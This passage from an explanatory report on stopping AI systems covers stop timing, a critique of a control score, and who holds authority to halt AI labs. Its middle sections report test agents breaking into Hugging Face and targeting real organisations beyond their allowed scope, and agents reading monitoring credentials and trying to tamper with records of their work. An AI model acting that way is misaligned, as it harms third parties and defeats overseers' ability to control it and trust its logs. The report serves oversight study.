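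The West Point results give some evidence that training helps, subject to the doubts already described. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire, since people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with almost none. Aviation has a longer record of training people to work with automation. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes pilots learning how automation fails and sometimes flying by hand to keep their skills. Reviewers could likewise handle some cases without AI. This would also show whether they are still better than the system at anything, and the bird and hotel experiments suggest that is worth knowing. The Straits Times article also reports that almost 30% of people in a Volvo experiment let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object, so it would be unwise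 to rely on alertness alone.

The last remedy is a right to refuse without penalty, and the case for it rests mainly on incentives. A reviewer who rejects a recommendation usually has to explain herself and delays everyone else, whereas approving takes one click. If the recommendation was right, her mistake may be obvious within hours, while a wrong approval may never come to light. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust an AI system more than its accuracy warrants, and then even well-trained individuals will approve bad recommendations.

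Just telling reviewers that they won't be punished for rejections is unlikely to change this. A manager could require a short written reason for approvals as well as rejections, and leave rejections out of the figures used to decide reviewers' pay and promotion. Someone should still examine the rejections afterwards, because these protections also cover careless ones, and the crew of the *Vincennes* had all the authority they needed to reject the machine's answer.

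## Stopping a running system and measuring control over it

A reviewer can reject an AI system's recommendation before anyone acts on it. Once an AI agent is running, someone has to notice that it has gone wrong and stop it. The agent keeps acting in the meantime, so a stop order is useful only if it takes effect before the agent causes harm.

### How long a stop takes

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, helped by two other agents, to pay its suppliers. At 2:00 p.m. the main agent starts preparing payments to the wrong bank accounts. The bank releases the day's payments at 3:00 p.m., and after that the company may never get the money back. To stop the payments in time, the company has to complete five steps.

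| Step | What has to happen | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the wrong account numbers | 20 |
| Decision | A manager with the authority to stop the agent orders a stop | 15 |
| Transmission | The order reaches all three agents | 2 |
| Effect | All three agents halt and cancel their waiting payments | 10 |
| Confirmation | Staff check the bank's own list for wrong payments | 8 |

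The total is 55 minutes, so the stop succeeds with five minutes to spare. In general, the condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{halt}} + t_{\text{confirm}} < T$$

where $T$ is the time from the start of the problem to the point of no return. Manheim and Homewood describe the same danger as a speed mismatch, in which harm arrives before people can understand the problem and react.

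The slowest process determines the halting time. The main agent might halt in one minute and the first helper in three. The second helper might take ten because it is in the middle of a batch. A stop button that reached only the main agent would seem fast, but the helpers would go on preparing payments.

Staff need time to confirm the stop because they may have to act again. If the bank's list still shows a wrong payment, they must resend the order, wait for it to take effect and check once more. That adds 20 minutes, for a total of 75 minutes, so in practice this company gets only one attempt.

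Authorising a second person to order a stop would save much more time than a faster stop button. If the only manager who can give the order is in a meeting and takes 25 minutes to respond, the total rises to 65 minutes. A button that transmitted the order instantly would only reduce that to 63.

After the stop, the company still has to pay its suppliers. If 100 invoices arrive each day and staff can pay 40 by hand, a three-day repair leaves 180 unpaid. This work comes after the deadline, so it isn't part of the sum, but the prospect of it can delay the decision to stop, because a manager who expects a stop to halt the business will want to be very sure before ordering one. A company that can manage without its agent for a few days can stop it on weaker evidence.

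Often the harm grows with every minute of delay, as it did when Knight Capital's trading software failed, and there is no single point of no return. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. At an even rate over 48 hours, each extra hour of delay would have allowed about 350 more events.

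### Trading halts

Where people would react too slowly, an organisation can decide in advance what will trigger a stop, as US stock exchanges do. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they stop trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

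This makes detection and decision almost instant, because nobody has to judge during a crash whether the fall is serious enough to halt trading. The 15-minute halts also end by rule, so nobody has to argue about when to reopen. US exchanges used the 7% halt on four days in March 2020.

A badly chosen trigger can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell far enough to trigger both halts on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the scheme. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the market closed at the second threshold.

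A trigger also responds only to what it measures. Knight's faulty router distorted the prices of dozens of shares, but the index hardly moved, so the market-wide halt did not take effect. For an AI agent, a useful trigger might be an attempt to contact any system outside an approved list. This would work like the limits on delegation discussed earlier, except that it would halt the whole agent instead of blocking one action. It would also interrupt some harmless work, which is a minor problem in a test but could be a serious one in a hospital.

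### Two incidents in July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, stopped its agents quickly once it knew there was a problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

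The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. The institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, at least two days later. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Had they done this in ten minutes, the time from the first unsanctioned action to containment would have fallen from about 49 hours to about 48.

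AISI attributes the delay partly to its monitoring, which covered its systems in general and detected the activity only after it had happened. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It is now adding monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope as they happen.

In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The attempt failed because a human maintainer rejected the code, not because of the stop. If the maintainer had been less careful, the point of no return might have passed before the institute noticed anything.

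Ending the runs didn't undo everything the agents had done. One agent had left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used, and the institute had to work with the site to remove what remained. A stop order needs to cover what agents leave online as well as the running software.

The rate of 10 in 122 is poor evidence about ordinary use because the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, the institute's setup mistakes also made the task look impossible to solve within the limits.

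Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents using an unofficial message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
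| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has shut down |
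| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |

The monitoring tool gave OpenAI two weeks' warning on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to a test, but the staff on call did not think the problem was serious enough to stop the test. Stopping that run alone might not have been enough. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered, though another team had seen it in May.

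A stop should therefore last until someone understands the cause, and deciding to restart deserves as much care as deciding to stop. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing whose agents were responsible. It caught and contained the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and disclosed it on 16 July, but it had no power over the agents themselves. OpenAI could have halted them but didn't know they were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

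Confirmation also failed. The missed version stayed available for six days after staff reported that the model family had shut down. It had little traffic, so it may have done no harm, but anyone relying on the first report would have believed the stop was complete.

Anyone confirming that agents have stopped also needs evidence those agents cannot alter. On 19 July the agents had read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of their work, but no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. This finding qualifies the earlier account by Rosenbacke and colleagues that the agents falsified their activity logs, because OpenAI apparently kept a reliable copy despite the tampering.

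OpenAI has since set deadlines. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. It expects teams that receive an urgent alert to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. But if nobody answers the alert, the agents keep running, just as the bombers would have kept going under the recall rule. OpenAI is working on software that would automatically end a test in that case.

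OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If the company's hindsight estimate is right, staff could have taken an hour for notification and a decision and still had almost a full day to halt the tests. They would not have had time to shut down the whole model family, which took at least three days after the alert of 19 July. The deadlines also work only if staff recognise that an alert is serious. On 27 June, staff knew which test had caused the alert and still let it continue.

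### The Control Quality Score

Staff may be more willing to act early if they have an option between a full stop and doing nothing. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a system that gradually restricts military AI agents as human control over them weakens. The system continuously calculates six measures, each between 0 and 1, where 1 means full control.

| Measure | What it compares | Alert below |
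|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | What operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | How much behaviour changed after an order and how much it should have changed | 0.6 |
| Belief | The agent's confidence in key assessments and the operator's | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | The budget for irreversible actions that remains and the original budget | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation | The time since the last check-in and the maximum allowed | 0.5 |
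| Swarm coherence | The number of agents that respond and follow orders and the total number | 0.7 |

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

$$\text{CQS} = \min(n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4, n_5, n_6)$$

Taking the minimum prevents good results from hiding a failure. If five of the six measures were 1 but the agent ignored every correction, the minimum would be 0, while the average would be 0.83, which counts as normal operation.

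The irreversibility budget deals with small actions that add up, like the purchases that exceeded a monthly limit. Each action $a_j$ has a score $\iota(a_j)$, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for something like transmitting authority to release a weapon. The remaining share of a budget $B$ is

$$n_4 = \max\left(1 - \frac{\iota(a_1) + \iota(a_2) + \dots + \iota(a_k)}{B},\ 0\right)$$

When the agent has used its whole budget, it must pause and ask a person for new authority. A group of agents also has a collective budget. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have 5 units each, or 40 in total, but together they may use only 25.

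The score then determines what the agent may do.

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Check-ins and test orders become more frequent |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | The agent may take only reversible actions, and its budget freezes |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | The agent may only protect itself and hold position, and a person must authorise each action |
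| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent returns to base, holds position or powers down |

Software outside the agent is meant to enforce these restrictions, for example by removing some of its tools, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. The test orders are small, harmless instructions that the agent cannot tell from ordinary ones. They could reveal that an agent has begun to ignore people before anything important depends on its obedience.

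Sahoo illustrates the system with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing.

| Minute | Event | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission begins | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | An enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones believe it | 0.64 | Elevated |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, and one only partly complies | 0.58 | Restricted |
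| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target | 0.71 | Elevated |
| 45 | The commander completes a scheduled check-in | 0.86 | Normal |

At minute 23 the lowest measure is belief, because the drones assign high confidence to a target that the commander has not endorsed. At minute 28 the disobedient drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The sensor time it keeps on the target also reduces its remaining irreversibility budget to 0.71.

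The final score of 0.86 contradicts Sahoo's formula. The score cannot exceed any of the six measures, so at least 86% of the budget would have to remain at minute 45. But the drone had already used 1.45 of the 5 units, leaving 71% at minutes 28 and 33, and cumulative use cannot shrink. The framework lets a commander replenish the budget, but no reset appears in the scenario. Without one, the score stays at 0.71 or below and the drones never return to normal operation.

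The correction measure is also inconsistent. At minute 28 the drone made 40% of the change the commander wanted, and Sahoo divides this by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67. At the other times with enough detail to check, the target appears to be 1.0. Using 1.0 throughout would reduce the score at minute 28 from 0.58 to 0.40, at the edge of the minimal level. The 0.6 target also keeps the correction measure above its own alert threshold, so a drone could ignore more than half of an order without setting off that alert.

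The thresholds also conflict with each other. Once an agent has used more than 40% of its irreversibility budget, the score falls below 0.6 and the agent may take only reversible actions. It can't spend the rest of the budget unless a person intervenes, so the alert at 30% remaining would normally come too late to warn anyone. A designer could fix this by rescaling the measure, but the conflict suggests that nobody has yet worked through the numbers for a realistic mission.

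The belief measure has a more serious weakness: it tracks disagreement between the person and the machine, regardless of which is right. If the commander had also believed the false data at minute 23, the belief measure would have stayed high. Since the next lowest measure was 0.85, the system would have reported normal operation. The score would be highest when automation bias was doing the most damage. An independent source of information would help, as it would with nuclear warnings.

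The score also leaves out the time remaining before harm. A drone with a score of 0.9 may be seconds from doing something irreversible, while one with a score of 0.5 may be an hour away. The budget doesn't solve this because a budget of 5 would cover several actions that each score 1. An action that serious needs its own order from a human, whatever the drone's score.

Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration against real systems and that the extra work could overload operators. An enemy could also force the drones into a restricted mode without attacking them, by feeding in false data that lowers the score. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within an approved range. That might help against an enemy but would also make the system less predictable for the commander.

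The general idea is still useful. A team that is unsure about an alert could cut an agent off from the internet and allow only reversible actions while it investigates. The five levels are a reasonable way to organise such steps, as long as nobody treats the current numbers as validated.

### Rating organisations and their systems

Manheim and Homewood rate how well an organisation plans its supervision. They adapt their scale from a Microsoft model of responsible AI practice:

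- **Level 1:** The organisation does not define the risks or publish how it controls them.
- **Level 2:** It publicises some safeguards, but these miss important risks.
- **Level 3:** It publicly and correctly matches risks with methods of supervision, but does not monitor all the important ones.
- **Level 4:** It adds suitable safeguards and analyses the tradeoffs, but only at some stages of development or without continuous monitoring.
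- **Level 5:** It covers all appropriate risks, including those disclosed for similar systems, and publishes its safeguards before even internal use.

The requirement about internal use is valuable because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The requirement to learn from similar systems also matters, because OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions at AISI. That was very little time to redesign a test, but it might have been enough to pause one and reconsider open internet access.

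However, the scale mostly rates planning and public documentation. An organisation could reach Level 5 and still need three days to find every copy of an agent. Manheim and Homewood also suggest measuring performance by multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If a company monitors 90% of its agents, detects 80% of the faults in those, and corrects 90% of what it detects, it corrects about 65% of all faults. Under Sahoo's minimum rule, the company would score 0.8. Multiplying is better for measuring a stop, because every step has to succeed.

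*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, covers system design. It sets out a framework for observing an AI system's state, changing that state and transferring control, including what to do if the transfer is uncertain. It also covers ways to verify that control works.

ISO/IEC's 2023 draft says that control should ideally pass to the person or outside system within reasonable time limits and with minimal interruption. It adds that a transfer has drawbacks and that both sides may be uncertain during it. This is useful guidance for designers, but they also need a numerical limit for "reasonable", which they can base on the time left before the point of no return.

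The draft deliberately doesn't specify who or what is in charge, so the controller can be "a human or another external agent". A system could presumably meet such a specification if another computer held the power to stop it. That may be the right design for a very fast system, but it isn't positive control unless an authorised person can also step in.

### What a stop drill would have to show

An organisation can find out how long it takes to stop a system by running a drill. The clock should start when the organisers introduce a fault. A drill at AISI that started the clock at the alarm would have measured less than an hour and missed the two days before the alarm. Staff on duty shouldn't know the drill is coming, and some drills should take place at night or when the usual manager is away.

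Drill organisers should include ambiguous warnings as well as obvious ones. OpenAI's staff traced the 27 June alert to its source but decided not to stop the system. A drill that began with an obvious emergency would not test that kind of decision.

To test whether the shutdown order reaches every process, the organisers could start a harmless extra copy of the agent without telling the responders. If the responders declare the shutdown complete while that copy is still running, the drill has failed. They should confirm the stop from records outside the agents' reach, such as a bank's list of payments or a separate log of network traffic.

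Staff should also practice undoing the fault under time pressure, since a hurried repair can spread the problem, as it did at Knight. They should then do the work without the AI for as long as a real repair might take. For a drone or a delivery vehicle, the drill has to check that the safe state is safe wherever the machine might be stopped, since a drone that can safely power down on the ground could crash if it did so in flight.

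The slowest result is more informative than the average. If four drills take 40 minutes and a fifth takes 90, the average is 50 minutes, but a company with a 60-minute deadline has failed one time in five. A customer or regulator could ask for the slowest time. Even 20 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 15%, by the same arithmetic as for planted errors.

Drills cost money and interrupt useful work, and a drill on a live system can cause real damage. A separate copy is safer for early attempts, but it may lack the forgotten helpers and old accounts that make a real stop difficult. A company that keeps missing its deadline can also try to extend it. The company in the payment example could ask its bank to hold unusual payments until the next day, giving staff many more hours to catch a mistake. If the deadline cannot move, the remaining option is to require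 a person's order before the action begins.

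## Who can stop an AI developer

Being able to stop a system quickly is no use if the people with the authority to order a stop decide not to. At a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable AI models, those people usually also want the next model finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, which are easily confused. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a system, a training run or a release, not just to warn or advise.

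| Who | Build | Check | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's executives and directors | They decide what to build | Through their staff | Yes |
| Its safety and security staff | They help | Yes | Sometimes, for a single test |
| Outside evaluators | No | Where the company gives them access | No |
| Investors | They pay for it | Mostly from what the company tells them | They can refuse further money |
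| Governments and courts | No | Where the law lets them demand information | Where the law gives them the power, within their own borders |

The staff have real but limited power, because OpenAI wrote the rule requiring its teams to pause after an unresolved alert and can change it.

### Three questions and three measures

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every laboratory to answer three questions in public:

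- Who inside can refuse, and who answers for a decision to go ahead?
- Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI helps to build new AI faster than people can check it?

Each answer would have to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under outside observation. A company that has never used or tested a stop should say so. For the number, Rosenbacke and colleagues favour counting decisions that changed after a challenge. A count of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops may come from careful supervision or from poor control earlier.

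They also propose three measures. The first would assign a decision owner to every consequential decision and require a record, made beforehand, of the evidence, any objections and whether the company could still reverse course. This would cover small decisions as well as releases. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that a test need not stop, and the record would have included the name of whoever accepted that advice. An independent supervisor would see the full record, and the public would see a summary without the objectors' names.

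Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company could add objections to the record after deciding, or keep perfect records that never lead to consequences. Too much personal exposure might also push a decision owner to choose whatever is easiest to defend, just as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The researchers therefore want reviewers to judge how the person handled the evidence and warnings, regardless of the outcome.

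The second measure puts a supervisor inside each laboratory, with an employee's access, independent funding and the authority to halt a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- allowing AI agents to operate outside a sealed test environment.

A concern would go to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the authority to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them.

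Rosenbacke and colleagues justify the third item on the list with the Hugging Face incident, but nobody had given those agents permission to leave their test environment, so a supervisor who could only refuse permission could not have stopped them. To cover such cases, the list would also need to include the power to halt a test that is already running.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this measure to fail in familiar ways if it is adopted half-heartedly. The laboratory may widen the exceptions to the supervisor's access until they cover everything important, or set the triggers so high that they are never met. It may also control the supervisor by choosing the staff and deciding when the contract ends.

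The third measure is to publish how long the company took to build each new generation of model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose building takes 90 days and reviewing takes 120. The first generation is ready on day 90 and its review ends on day 210, when the company has finished the second generation and is 30 days into building the third. With only one review team, the delay grows with every generation. A second team would stop it growing, but each review would still end after the next generation was complete.

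Rosenbacke and colleagues focus more on whether the company carries forward unresolved findings, which they call review debt. They don't treat any particular ratio as dangerous, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. Each laboratory would state in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step. If it had to complete the whole review before training the next generation, each generation in the example would take 210 days instead of 90. A company that was the only one to adopt such a rule would quickly fall behind.

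A company can also manipulate both the building time and the review time, for example by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hard questions. Once there is a supervisor, it would therefore measure these times itself.

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that laboratories publish their answers, their two times and their rule. A laboratory could therefore complete this first step by stating that no outsider can stop it, which would at least tell customers and legislators what is missing. A contract would then give the supervisor authority to stop a laboratory, and a law would eventually make that authority last. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing a very expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country.

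### Pauses that companies choose for themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 that committed it to stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from May 2025, reports that Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, including detailed warning tests, before it reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing those tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise and that its policy did define the capability thresholds for the fourth level.

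A larger change followed in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a pause by one company may just hand the lead to a less careful one. But if two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither has to pause, even though the pressure to skip checks is greatest in a close race.

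Companies still paused in 2026 when they had an immediate reason. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI stopped more work, and for longer:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 18 August | It announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models |
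| 28 August | It restarts its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 20 September | It stops a training run after an agent gets past network controls |
| By 25 September | It pauses all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools |
| 28 September | The press reports that it has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI paused training of its top AI models in September after an agent bypassed internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI shelved a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

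These decisions show that a leading company can stop valuable work. The shelved release is particularly encouraging because OpenAI acted on test results before the public used the model. However, OpenAI paused training only after agents had got past its controls, and it alone decided when training could restart. The second incident came 23 days after the August restart. When OpenAI announced the pauses, it also didn't say who made the decision, so the public can't tell whether that person would have the authority to pause training again over an executive's objection.

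### The outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that evaluators there would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies have since begun programmes, on quite different terms.

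Anthropic was the first to give such access, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly criticise those redactions.

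Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their tasks are mostly narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

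- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of this kind so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides which requests for more access to grant. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing and workspace. Transluce controls its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

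The restriction on internal models matters because an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar problem in another such model, it would have to leave that out of its public report. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

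This may be the closest thing outsiders have to a way of stopping a developer. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release over safety concerns. An evaluator's warning can therefore reach people with the authority to order a stop, although they can ignore it. Delaying a release also would not have prevented the harm caused by the July agents, because it occurred during testing.

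Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to its announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know that something was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential.

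Critics think evaluators will miss problems if they can't talk freely to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

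Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes that. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Formal access to staff is much less useful if they expect to be punished for speaking candidly.

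The evaluators have started at Anthropic and have signed agreements with OpenAI, where Transluce's access was to begin in early December, but they still cannot halt training or a release. Transluce's terms give it no such power, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observed in October that no laboratory had described any outsider who had it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

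Publishing findings can still put pressure on a company. A customer may refuse to buy a model that METR has criticised, and a regulator may use the report as evidence. That pressure works best before a release, when the model is easier to change. A report published months later mainly helps with the company's next model.

### What the law allows

Some outsiders have legal power over developers, but most arrangements governments have discussed fall well short of a power to halt training.

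| Arrangement | Who can give an order | What they can order | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | The European Commission | Hand over information or access; reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A breach of the rules, or a serious risk that an evaluation has found | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | A judge | Change business practices; give up profits | A finding that OpenAI broke state law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
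| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Nobody, though an approved private body could withdraw a certificate | Nothing directly | The developer no longer meets the body's standards | Loss of a defence in some lawsuits |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | None | None |

The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one, up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

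This comes close to stop authority over a product. It is much weaker over development, because the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could probably remove a dangerous model from sale in Europe, but its power over a training run in California is doubtful. The Commission may also hold talks with the company before it acts, which is sensible when a problem develops slowly but would not help in an emergency.

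The most forceful attempt in the United States so far is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident and similar events. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

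The state relies on two older bodies of law, one on unfair business practices and the other on public nuisance. The financial penalty could be small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

That sum would barely affect OpenAI, though a court might count every misled customer as a separate violation, which would make the total far larger. The request for an injunction is more important. An injunction is a court order that would require OpenAI to change how it works, and a judge can punish a company that disobeys one. In principle, it could restrict how the company tests its models.

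No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI argues that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state filed its case four months after the incident. A court can change a company's future conduct, but it is badly placed to stop an agent that is already acting.

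Two California bills from 2025 would have expanded independent checking of AI. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Better auditors would be useful, but neither proposal would have given an auditor the power to halt a training run.

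The White House accord is weaker still, because it is voluntary and does not itself penalize a company that breaks it. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that signed it in late September, and they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support that commitment.

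A public promise may still have some legal effect. Part of California's case is that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, a company that signed the accord and then ignored it might face a similar claim. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

### Bank supervision and Credit Suisse

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues like the comparison but think Anthropic has copied only the examiners' presence on site. A bank supervisor can move from a question to a warning and then to an order, such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. The bank knows that each step can follow the last, so the supervisor rarely needs the most severe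 powers.

A bank can't withhold funding from a supervisor whose decisions it dislikes. Many countries do fund supervision through a levy on banks, but the levy is compulsory. A voluntary fund for AI supervisors would lack that protection until a law required companies to contribute.

Credit Suisse is a hard test for the analogy because its supervisor, the Swiss authority FINMA, already had most of what Rosenbacke and colleagues want for AI. FINMA had legal independence, access to the bank and broad powers. It used many of those powers and raised concerns for years. The bank still collapsed in March 2023, and the Swiss authorities arranged its takeover by UBS over a weekend.

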